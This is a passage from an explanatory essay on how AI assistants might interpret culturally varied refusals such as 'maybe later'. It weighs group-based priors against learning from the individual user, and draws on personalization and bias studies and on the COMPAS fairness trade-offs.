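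A user with the cue therefore follows the polite convention with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. Her reply is a refusal with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 59%. For a user without the cue, the same calculation gives a 35% probability of refusal.

| What the system assumes | Refusal, with the cue | Refusal, without the cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue proves the group, and the group proves the convention | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
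| The cue proves the group, but members differ | 62% | 32% | 30 points |
| Both steps are uncertain | 59% | 35% | 24 points |

The gap in the last row is the product of how well each step separates the two kinds of user:

(0.9 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24

Each step looks fairly reliable by itself, but together they lose most of the information. Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect cue would widen the gap only from 24 points to 30. The assistant would ask in both cases under the penalties from the first example on asking. A system that merged the steps would hold back at 80% and act at 20%, and would be overconfident both times.

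If someone refuses differently in English and in Thai, the language of her message is evidence about which convention she is following, even when the system already knows where she comes from. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats a cue only as evidence of the user's group.

### Four users with misleading cues

These users are invented.

| User | What a cue would predict | What may be true |
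|---|---|---|
| A Japanese engineer who writes in English | From her language: she refuses as English speakers do | She uses English words but refuses as she would in Japanese |
| A Canadian whose parents came from Iran | From his name: his first "no" may be a ritual refusal | He practises taarof with his grandparents and means "no" when he tells an assistant |
| A Thai manager at an American company | From her name: she uses the same conventions in every message | She is more direct in English at work than in Thai |
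| A German nurse who lives in Tokyo | From her locale setting: she hedges as Japanese speakers do | She still refuses as she did in Germany |

Linguists call the engineer's habit pragmatic transfer, which means carrying the conventions of one language into another. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz examined it in the 1990 study that produced the classification of refusals. They compared Japanese people refusing in Japanese, Japanese people refusing in English and Americans refusing in English. The Japanese participants' English refusals showed signs of transfer in the choice of formulas, their order and the content of the excuses.

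Takahashi and Beebe suggested in 1987 that advanced Japanese learners of English might transfer more Japanese conventions than beginners do, because they know enough English to express Japanese forms of politeness. Their own data did not establish this. If they were right, a system that treated fluent English as a sign of English conventions would often be wrong about its most fluent second-language users.

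Transfer could reverse the meaning of an answer to a negative question. If the engineer replies "yes" to "Don't you want it?", she may be following the English rule or the Japanese one, and the word alone doesn't show which.

A system can't simply apply the conventions of a user's first language either. That would have made the Korean speakers in the Texas study look more indirect than they said they were.

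The best evidence about users like the Canadian comes from the heritage speakers on TaarofBench, who followed taarof less often than native speakers but more often than people with no Iranian background. Their average of 60% could mean that most heritage speakers follow the custom some of the time, or that some follow it fully and others hardly at all. Eleven participants are too few to show which pattern is more common, and a system can't tell from a user's name how closely that person follows the custom. The scenes were also all set in Iran, which may have prompted people to follow customs they would ignore with an assistant in Toronto.

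### Switching conventions with the situation

The Thai manager resembles the employees in the 2003 experiment. When those employees answered in English, they reported being more direct at work than outside it, but when they answered in Thai, they did not. Psychologists call this sort of change cultural frame switching. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Multicultural Minds* (2000), Hong, Morris and colleagues showed bicultural people pictures of American or Chinese icons and found that their thinking shifted towards the culture in the pictures. Maricopa Community Colleges' teaching page *Cultural Switching* describes a similar result from a 2002 study by Benet-Martínez and colleagues, in which Chinese Americans who had seen American icons, such as Superman, were more inclined to explain behaviour by people's inner characteristics.

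Hong and colleagues argue that people can hold several sets of cultural knowledge, and that whether they use one depends partly on how easily it comes to mind. *How Cultures Move Through Minds*, a working paper on the same approach, adds that the knowledge must also apply to the situation. A Chinese American user might therefore switch conventions with the topic as well as the language. She might refuse one way when planning a family wedding and another when filing expenses, even if she writes every message in English.

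These experiments measured how people explain behaviour, so they don't show that people also change how they refuse. The Thai experiment is more relevant, but it relied on people's ratings of their own directness. If refusals do switch in this way, there is no single useful answer to which group a user belongs to. An assistant would need to track the language and topic of each reply, both in its group prior and in its record of the user's own habits. It would learn more slowly, since ten replies in English and ten in Thai would count as two short records instead of one long one.

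### Where people live and how they refuse

The German nurse's locale setting shows where she lives, or perhaps only where her employer bought the phone. For some requests, that is the information an assistant needs. If she asks what a chair costs, she probably wants the price in yen.

The tests by Miao and colleagues are of this kind. Most of their cues, such as postal codes and electrical standards, depend on where someone lives. Their formula for a good answer also has fewer steps than the one for refusals:

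P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Here, y is the answer, X is the conversation and B is the user's background. The formula goes directly from the background to the answer, with no separate step for checking whether this person follows the local convention. That is reasonable for units of measurement, which countries standardize, but moving to Tokyo doesn't by itself change how a person says no.

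In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B could easily name the intended country (South Korea, France or Brazil) from the language alone. But the test allowed only one correct country per language, so the result is not strong evidence that language identifies the group. A user who writes French may live in Montreal or Dakar, and one who writes Portuguese may live in Lisbon.

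Even when the model could identify the country, it didn't always use that information. It gave 29% of the prices in US dollars when it had only the translated question, and 5% when the conversation contained two further cues.

### What models infer from a name or a dialect

Names and styles of speech are less clear cues than languages. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues to the same identity affect a model in the same way. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked for advice about healthcare, a salary or the law. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, through a first name, earlier conversations or a direct statement. For race, they also translated prompts into African American Vernacular English. They tested GPT-5.2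 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The models also had to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
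| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

Some of these low figures may reflect sensible caution, because not everyone who uses the dialect is Black and "unknown" was a permitted answer. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when a prompt contained no cue. The two open models instead assumed that nearly all users who gave no cue were white, and OLMo also assumed this of almost every user whose race was only implied.

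OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its advice changed more with dialect than that of either other model. A cue can evidently affect what a model does without leading it to name a group. An assistant might similarly read a non-native speaker's "maybe later" differently because her grammar is unusual, even if it has formed no view of where she comes from.

### Whether different cues have the same effect

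Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed a model's answer to each question, compared with giving no cue. They then correlated these changes between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues for the same racial group produced the same pattern of changes.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
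| Names and direct statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the identity it was supposed to signal. The correlation between Black and white users was 0.98 when the researchers used the same kind of cue for both, but the correlation between different kinds of cue for the same race was only 0.66. Format probably explains part of this, since adding a note about the user's name or a long earlier conversation can change an answer regardless of which name or conversation is used.

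The direction of the racial difference also depended on the cue, which format can't explain. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue led to higher outcomes for Black users and another led to lower ones, by margins too large to be due to chance. An evaluation that used a single cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six cues, including names, stated identities, and real and generated conversation histories, and raises the same problem for research on personalization.

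The correct answers to these questions didn't depend on the user's race or gender, so any difference between groups was an error. When a system interprets refusals, some differences between groups would be correct. The study also covered only two racial groups in one country and no conventions of speech. But it gives developers a good reason to test their system with the cues it will actually receive. An assistant that interprets replies well when its instructions state "The user is Iranian" may behave quite differently when it has only a Persian name or a few unusual phrases.

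### Assumptions a model doesn't state

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that asking a model about a user's background can miss much of what it assumes about that user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which simulated users introduced themselves and then asked for advice over six rounds. In some conversations, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users, while in others the topics were neutral. The tests covered three small open models and thirteen groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

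When users who had not stated an identity asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from a model's internal activity. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

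A probe may extract information from a model that the model doesn't use. Gemma's probe also became more erratic over long neutral conversations, so its exact percentages may be imprecise. However, some of the models' answers changed too. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

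Stating an identity helped, but it didn't always prevent errors. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another one, the probes assigned the wrong gender for Llama in up to 38.6% of cases. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected such errors by shifting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity. When users hadn't stated an identity, the researchers tried to shift the model towards having no information about the user, but its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

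Miao and colleagues found almost the opposite, that models named the user's country when asked but often failed to apply it. The two results are compatible because guessing a country from a French phone number is less sensitive than guessing someone's race from a hobby, and the prompt for the country task told the models to answer in the form "The user is from [nation]". Together, the studies suggest that a model's stated guess about a user is a poor guide to what affects its answers. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant reads "I'll think about it" differently for users with Japanese names would have to change the name and compare the readings.

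### Members who don't follow the group's norms

A system that identifies the group correctly still has to work out whether this member follows its conventions. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with health advice. It used 60 simulated people from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and randomly assigned each person some of their culture's values, so some people followed a norm, such as deferring to elders about treatment, while others from the same culture avoided it. Each person had 18 earlier conversations, which revealed their position but never named their culture. The models then answered 52 health questions for each person.

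The table shows how often GPT-5.2's advice suited the person's position on a norm.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Norms the person followed | Norms the person avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The question and a list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The model scored well on people who depart from their culture's norms, but it did almost as well with no information about them, probably because its ordinary advice already ignored those norms. The earlier conversations contained the evidence it needed, but improved its scores by only three to four percentage points.

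The scores are approximate because another model graded the advice, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on fewer than two-thirds of the responses they checked. Because values were assigned at random, the benchmark also can't show how many real Afghans or Nepalis follow a norm. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a model will notice by itself when a user departs from her group. Stating the person's norms helped more than leaving the model to infer them, at least for the norms people followed. This favours letting users record their conventions on a settings page.

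### When an AI has written the user's email

An assistant with access to a user's sent mail could look at how she turns down colleagues instead of relying on her name or locale, but this works only if she wrote the emails herself. In their experiment with Japanese and American employees, Sakai and colleagues also tested what happens when people start from an AI draft. Each person wrote one email to a boss without help, one with a direct draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic draft available. The researchers counted polite and indirect expressions per 100 words and compared each AI-assisted email with the one the same person had written alone.

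| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

People's style changed most when the draft went against their country's usual style. Compared with a matching draft, the change was about 16 times as large for the Japanese writers and about 9 times as large for the Americans. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft.

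Giving both groups the same draft therefore removed much of the difference between them. The Japanese average fell relative to the American one by about 3.2 expressions per 100 words with the direct draft and about 4.7 with the indirect draft. The drafts contrasted strongly, and the researchers analysed only people who had asked for a draft both times, so everyday use may have a smaller effect. They also didn't test whether a reader or a model could still tell which country a writer came from.

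In this experiment, the language would have revealed that, because everyone wrote in their native language. More would probably be lost with someone like the Japanese engineer, whose apologies and vague excuses might be the only sign that she isn't following English conventions. An English draft could remove them, leaving her assistant with a record of refusals in a style she would never use when typing a quick reply to it.

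The problem affects individual adaptation as well as group priors, because an assistant that learns from such emails partly learns the habits of the model that drafted them. Short replies such as "I'll think about it" are probably more reliable evidence, since few people would ask an AI to write four words. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a writing tool could also learn from the edits people make to its drafts. If the engineer keeps adding an apology before each refusal, the assistant learns something about her that it couldn't learn from the rest of the email. However, people who keep about nine-tenths of a draft leave few edits to learn from.

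## How much a prior helps with a new user, and for how long

A new user has given an assistant no sent mail, edited drafts or earlier replies to learn from. Supporters of priors predict that information about other people helps most at this point, and that its advantage shrinks with each reply whose meaning the assistant learns. In the Beta example, the group's weight fell to half after ten such replies, but only because the example assumed a prior worth ten replies.

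Researchers have measured how large this advantage is and how long it lasts for predictions of preferences and behaviour, such as which car people would choose or where they go in the afternoon, but not for approval and refusal. The systems in these studies also had easier evidence to learn from. Someone who picks the cheaper car has shown which one she prefers, while "I'll think about it" teaches an assistant little about her habits until it finds out what she meant. If it finds out for only one reply in five, it needs about fifty replies to learn as much as it would from ten whose meaning it knew. A prior may therefore stay useful for longer when interpreting refusals than when predicting purchases.

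### What a language model can guess before the first choice

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model to estimate, before new users had made any choices, how they would weigh their options. They used seven public datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Only the London travel data recorded real decisions, while the others recorded choices people made in a survey.

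For a Swiss traveller, the prompt might describe a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns 50,000 to 100,000 francs, commutes second class and pays her own fare. The model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to go by train or car rather than by a proposed high-speed magnetic train. If the estimate is 30 francs an hour, a journey that takes half an hour longer has to be 15 francs cheaper to appeal to her equally.

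The researchers convert these answers into weights, β, for a standard model of choice. The probability that someone picks option j is

P(j) = exp(x_j · β) / Σ_l exp(x_l · β)

where x_j lists the features of option j, such as its time and cost, and the sum runs over all the options. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the language model's answers, and Bayes' rule adjusts it after each choice the user makes. The uninformed prior that they compared it with centres every weight on zero, so it doesn't even assume that people dislike paying more.

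The table shows the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly for 100 new users per dataset, before it had any data on their choices.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, told only the task | Language model, told the task and the user's details | Prior fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 |
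| New cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 |

When the language model was given the user's details, its prior did better than the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are somewhat inflated, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both sets of travel data. Compared with guessing, the gain is 37 points instead of 40 for London trips and 28 instead of 37 for Swiss travel.

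On most datasets, though, the model did about as well without any information about the individual user. Given only the description "a US car buyer", it can predict that buyers like low prices and quick acceleration.

The user's details clearly helped with travel and beer, where some of them bore directly on the choice. The London travel profiles included whether someone had a driving licence or free public transport, and the beer profiles included how often someone bought beer. For credit cards, the model received only age, gender and income, and its accuracy fell by about three points. On the three car datasets, the details made no detectable difference.

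Age appears in all seven datasets, and gender and income in six each. None includes the user's language or ethnic background. The country appears only in the task description, so the study can't measure how much it would add to a user's profile.

The two new-car datasets allow a rough comparison between countries because American and Chinese buyers answered the same survey. Information about the task raised the language model's accuracy by 23 points for the American buyers and 8 points for the Chinese buyers. The fitted prior also did worse with the Chinese buyers, but the language model achieved three-quarters of the fitted prior's gain in the United States and less than three-fifths in China. A model's guesses about refusals could similarly be better for some communities than for others.

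### What a small survey is worth

The last column of the table shows a prior that Arcanjo and colleagues fitted to the choices of 284 to 1,204 other people. It used no details about the new user, yet it beat the language model's prior on every dataset except beer. Its lead on the Swiss dataset could be due to chance.

They then fitted such priors to smaller surveys, this time with the users' details, to see how many people it took to match the language model. On log loss, which also penalizes misplaced confidence, the model matched priors fitted to about 6 to 40 users. On accuracy, it matched priors fitted to at most about six users, except for beer, where the number was about 65.

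If refusals are similar, a company could find out what a few dozen members of a community meant by their replies, and use that instead of a language model's guesses about the community. It would need to verify several replies from each member, since the people in these surveys made between 6 and 17 choices each.

A language model also seems to judge poorly how sure it should be. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range around each of its answers about Swiss travellers, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned as quickly as it did with their own fixed width. Before seeing any choices, the narrow prior predicted 66.5% of them correctly, compared with 62.5% for the wider one. But after six choices its log loss had fallen only from 0.883 to 0.842, while the wider prior's had fallen from 0.853 to 0.624. A designer who tested an assistant only on users'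 first replies could easily pick a prior that is slow to change in response to later ones.

### How quickly the advantage fades

For London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy, though not in log loss, after a single observed choice. For Chinese car buyers, the language model's lead fell to between one and three points. The language model was still two to four points ahead after 6 choices for Swiss travel, 12 for American car buyers and 11 for credit cards.

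The prior fitted to other people's choices kept more of its lead. At the end, it was still ahead of the language model's prior on all seven datasets, by about one to seven points. How long a prior helps therefore depends on its quality as well as the amount of personal data.

A recommendation system with real users shows a similar decline, although the newcomers were comments, not people. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) compares a prior based on gender with one that treats all comments alike. The gender prior raised the click rate by 9.5% among comments already shown 10 to 49 times, by 6.7% among those shown 50 to 199 times, and by 3.1% after that. A second prior, based on the comments' content, raised clicks by 7.8% in the first range but lowered them by 4.2% in the last, which suggests that a prior can reduce clicks if it keeps its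 influence for too long.

### Labels that change predictions without improving them

*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested demographic labels more directly. It used a week of phone location data for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China, and each person's age band, gender, occupation and income. In 1,000 cases, a language model ranked 100 places by how likely the person was to go there next, once with these attributes and once without. The table shows how often the model ranked the right place first.

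| Earlier days of movements the model saw | Without attributes | With attributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| One | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Two | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Six | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The person's own history more than tripled the model's accuracy, while the attributes made no detectable difference at any point. Even the first row includes the person's movements that morning. In a test with 500 people, the researchers removed those movements too, and the model was right 2.6% of the time without attributes and 2.4% with them.

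Adding the attributes changed the model's first choice in 27.9% of cases, so the model wasn't ignoring them. Among 800 people, it was right about 19.8% of the time without any attributes. Accuracy rose only to 20.4% with the person's own attributes and fell to 15.0% with someone else's. This is worrying for an assistant that infers a user's background from her name, because it may guess wrong.

The result for people with no history is weak evidence. Random guessing would have been right 1% of the time, so at 2.6% the model could hardly predict anything, with or without attributes. The list of places was also peculiar, because the 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person. The real destination was therefore the farthest on the list in 62% of cases, and a rule that always picked the farthest place would have beaten every model in the study. Wang and colleagues accept that attributes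 might be more useful in a different kind of test.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The uninformed prior in *Agentic-Priors* contained no information about how people choose, so a system could beat it with general knowledge alone. In the Shenzhen study, the same language model made both predictions, so both used its general knowledge and only the labels differed. The credit-card data come closest to the Shenzhen comparison, and age, gender and income didn't help there either.

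Two other projects suggest, consistent with partial pooling, that labels matter mainly when better evidence is missing. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that demographics generally added little to predictions of individuals' judgments, except in one opinion dataset where political affiliation was highly predictive. Descriptions drawn from a person's own earlier judgments usually did better, and combining the two generally did best. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates people's answers to questions about values, reports that demographics are largely redundant when the system has direct evidence of someone's values but can guide its guesses when it doesn't.

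### Learning from other users without labels

A prior doesn't need labels. The prior fitted to other people's choices in the first table used no personal details. An assistant could similarly learn from what its other users' replies turned out to mean, without recording where those users came from.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with CAPE, a system that uses earlier users' complete preferences to learn which ones go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. CAPE asks a new user a few questions, chosen for how much the answers should reveal about her other preferences, and predicts the ones it hasn't asked about.

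The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning problems, with simulated users who differed in how they wanted an answer explained. Each user typically cared about two to four features of the explanation, and CAPE could ask about five of 15 features. Another model scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is an answer written without any knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with full knowledge. CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a system that learned what to ask by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. To reach the same score as CAPE, that system needed from 2.5 times as many questions on mathematics to more than 15 times as many on social and everyday reasoning.

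A system that asked new users nothing and gave everyone what users wanted on average scored about 75.5. CAPE's five questions added only about five points to that, and the reinforcement learning system scored lower even with its questions. In this test, most of the benefit came from knowing about other users. When the researchers stopped CAPE from using the links between preferences, further questions barely raised its score above that of the system that asked nothing.

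All the users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less consistent. Simulated preferences may also follow more regular patterns than real ones, which would favour a system that relies on those patterns. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which uses feedback from similar users to personalize for new ones, found that people who cared about the same feature of a screen could want opposite things. For example, some liked images as a visual aid, while others found them distracting.

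As an invented example, suppose an assistant's records suggest two kinds of user. Softeners, who make up 30% of users, mean "maybe later" as a refusal 80% of the time and "if you like" as a reluctant answer 60% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 20% and 10%. The assistant would initially estimate a 25% probability (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) that a new user's "if you like" is reluctant.

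Then her first "maybe later" turns out to be a refusal. The probability that she is a softener rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and the probability that her "if you like" is reluctant rises to 42%, although she has never said it. Someone who grew up in Osaka and someone who grew up in Ohio could both be softeners. The assistant could still end up with types that closely match nationalities, since people's habits carry information about where they come from. In *ExpertIVS*, country was the easiest attribute to recover from descriptions of people's values.

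### Starting from one record

*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of adapting a language model to a user. The first trains a private adapter, a set of about four million extra numbers, for each user. The second, LINEUP, learns a bank of adjustments from many other users, picks the ones that suit the new user's history and current request, and fits only eight numbers to that user.

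They tested both on one classification task, with a single earlier example from each new user. The table reports macro-F1, an F1 score that gives every category equal weight, so it also reflects how well a system handles the rarer ones.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 78.3% | 0.536 |
| Private adapter, one example | 79.3% | 0.536 |
| LINEUP, one example | 80.6% | 0.560 |
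| Private adapter, full history | 80.1% | 0.556 |
| LINEUP, full history | 82.2% | 0.621 |

With one example, LINEUP did about as well as the private adapter did with the user's whole history. That example gave LINEUP more than half of the accuracy gain it would get from the full history, but less than a third of the macro-F1 gain. Rarer categories seem to need more evidence from the user, and the same might be true when an assistant interprets phrases that a user seldom says.

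The differences are small, and the base model, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Choosing the right shared adjustments also mattered a great deal. On another task, a version of LINEUP without the eight individual numbers scored 63.4%. When it chose from a random part of the bank, it scored only 49.7%, barely better than the 47.0% scored with no personalization.

Some systems learn quickly from feedback without a prior. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes two answers to each request and asks which the user prefers. The first follows its current estimate of her taste, and the second also tries something it is less sure about. Such experiments are harmless when the user is choosing between two paragraphs, but an assistant can't test whether "if you like" means yes by sending the contract. It has to learn from safer decisions or from questions, so it will probably learn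 more slowly than these systems. This is another reason to expect a prior to matter for longer.

### An experiment with refusals

To settle the matter for refusals, researchers would have to test real replies from several communities. They could recruit native speakers of, say, Japanese, Persian, German and English, including some who live abroad or write to the assistant in a second language. For a few weeks, each person would use an assistant that proposes purchases, messages and bookings. Participants would get a budget and keep whatever they didn't spend, so an unwanted purchase would cost them money.

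The assistant would hold each action until a researcher had asked the participant privately what the reply meant. The participant would answer with a complete statement, either "I wanted it", "I didn't want it" or "I hadn't decided". The participant would know that the assistant never sees this answer, which should make it easier to admit that a polite yes meant no. The researchers would have to check clear replies as well as doubtful ones.

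They could then run four systems on the same replies in their original order, and reveal each verified meaning only after the system had guessed.

| System | How it reads the first reply | What it does with verified replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed group convention | By what is usual in the user's presumed group | Ignores them |
| Individual learning | With no assumption either way | Updates its estimates for this user |
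| Group prior with updating | By what is usual in the user's presumed group | Updates its estimates for this user |
| Behavioural prior with updating | By what other participants' replies meant, without labels | Updates its estimates for this user |

The main result would be how often each system makes errors of mistaken consent and mistaken refusal on a user's first, second, fifth, tenth and fiftieth reply. If supporters of group conventions are right, individual learning should start well behind the group prior and take a long time to catch up. If it catches up after two or three replies, the group prior would help little for anyone who uses an assistant for more than a day. Comparing the group prior with the behavioural prior would show whether the labels add anything that other users' replies don't. The researchers could also give the group systems another participant's label, as Wang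 and colleagues did, to measure how much harm a wrong label does and how long the harm lasts.

All four systems should be allowed to ask the user about unclear replies, under the same rule. Otherwise, one system could make fewer mistakes just by asking more often, without interpreting her replies any better.

The first reply would be the hardest to study, since each participant has only one. If one system misread 30% of first replies and another 20%, researchers who tested them on separate people would need about 290 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running every system on the same recorded replies should reduce that number, but it can't show how people adjust to an assistant that misunderstands them. A participant whose hints kept failing might start saying a plain "no" by the third day, so the researchers would eventually have to give each system to its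 own group of users.

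## Who bears the errors, and whether using group membership is unfair

Even if such an experiment identified the system that makes the fewest mistakes, its mistakes might fall mainly on a few users. Suppose the reply "if you like" is always either a refusal or an approval. For 95% of users, it is a refusal 20% of the time, and for the other 5%, 80% of the time. As in the first example on asking, a mistake in either direction has a penalty of 4 and a question a penalty of 1.

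An assistant with one rule for everyone estimates the probability of a refusal as 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.23. Acting has an expected loss of 0.92, slightly less than the loss from asking, so the assistant acts on every "if you like". This overrides a refusal in 20% of those replies from the majority and 80% of those from the minority.

With a group prior, the assistant holds back when a member of the minority says "if you like", and it is wrong only 20% of the time on average. But some members of the minority may use the phrase as the majority does. When one of them says it, she wants the assistant to go ahead 80% of the time. Because the assistant always holds back, the single rule would have suited her much better.

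The table shows the expected loss per reply, and the total if 1,000 users each give one.

| Policy | Majority user | Average minority user | Minority user who speaks like the majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act for everyone | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 920 |
| Act for the majority, hold back for the minority | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 800 |
| Act for the majority, ask the minority | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 810 |
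| Ask everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Holding back for the minority gives the lowest total loss, but the loss of 3.20 then falls on the group's atypical members instead of its typical ones. Asking the minority adds only 10 to the total, and nobody's expected loss exceeds 1, but 5% of users keep answering questions that the others never see. Asking everyone removes that difference, but compared with acting for everyone, it raises the majority's total loss by 190 and lowers the minority's by 110.

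The table also assumes that the assistant knows which group each user belongs to, but cues can mislead. When a group is small, even a good cue flags many people outside it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users belong to the minority, and a cue identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the majority. It flags 45 minority users and about 48 majority users. A flagged user's "if you like" has a 49% chance of being a refusal, so the assistant should ask her what she means rather than hold back.

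### Why the errors can't be equal in every sense

A dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend, concerned a similar problem. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims can be true. When one group reoffends more often than another, a tool whose predictions are equally reliable for both can still make different kinds of error about them.

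Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this conflict. Applied to refusals, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the replies that receive a score of 80%, 80% are refusals in each group.
- **Balance for refusals:** replies that really are refusals receive the same average score in each group.
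- **Balance for approvals:** replies that really are approvals receive the same average score in each group.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or refusals are equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those two cases.

In the example, the single rule gives every reply a score of 23%, so it meets both balance conditions. It isn't calibrated within groups, because the true rates are 20% for the majority and 80% for the minority. The group prior is calibrated, but it assigns a score of 80% to a minority user who approves and 20% to a majority user who approves.

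The errors that result are surprising:

| | Single rule: majority | Single rule: minority | Group prior: majority | Group prior: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals misread | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Approvals misread | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All replies misread | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The single rule meets the usual definition of equal error rates, which compares the two groups separately on refusals and on approvals. Yet it misreads the minority four times as often, because it misreads all refusals and most of the minority's replies are refusals. The group prior has completely different error rates for the two groups under that definition, but it misreads the same share of each group's replies overall. A designer who insisted on equal error rates in this case would choose the single rule, which is worse for the minority.

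A more discriminating system would still face the conflict. In the revised *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova considers tools that make a yes-or-no prediction. Let p be the share of a group's replies that are refusals, v the share of "refusal" verdicts that are correct, and m the share of refusals that the system misses. For every 100 replies, the system then correctly identifies 100p(1 − m) refusals. Dividing by v gives its total number of "refusal" verdicts, and the incorrect ones are a fraction 1 − v of that total. The share of approvals that it misreads as refusals is therefore

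[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Suppose that in both groups the assistant detects 80% of refusals, and 80% of its "refusal" verdicts are correct. It then misreads 5% of approvals in a group where 20% of replies are refusals, but 80% of approvals in a group where 80% of replies are refusals. Someone in the second group who approves would rarely get what she asked for, even though the assistant's "refusal" verdicts are equally reliable in both groups.

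Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one fairness condition over another, and the best choice may differ between courts and assistants. A court may detain a defendant to protect other people, so he has a strong complaint if his group bears more of the mistaken detentions. An assistant works for the user whose reply it is reading, and she normally benefits if it estimates her meaning as accurately as possible. That favours calibration, though calibration doesn't help a user whose group membership leads the assistant to misread her.

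If the user answers honestly, asking her what she means comes closest to the exception for perfect prediction. An assistant that never asks will misread these words one time in five, even if it knows that she means no 80% of the time when she uses them.

### When a profile pulls people towards their group

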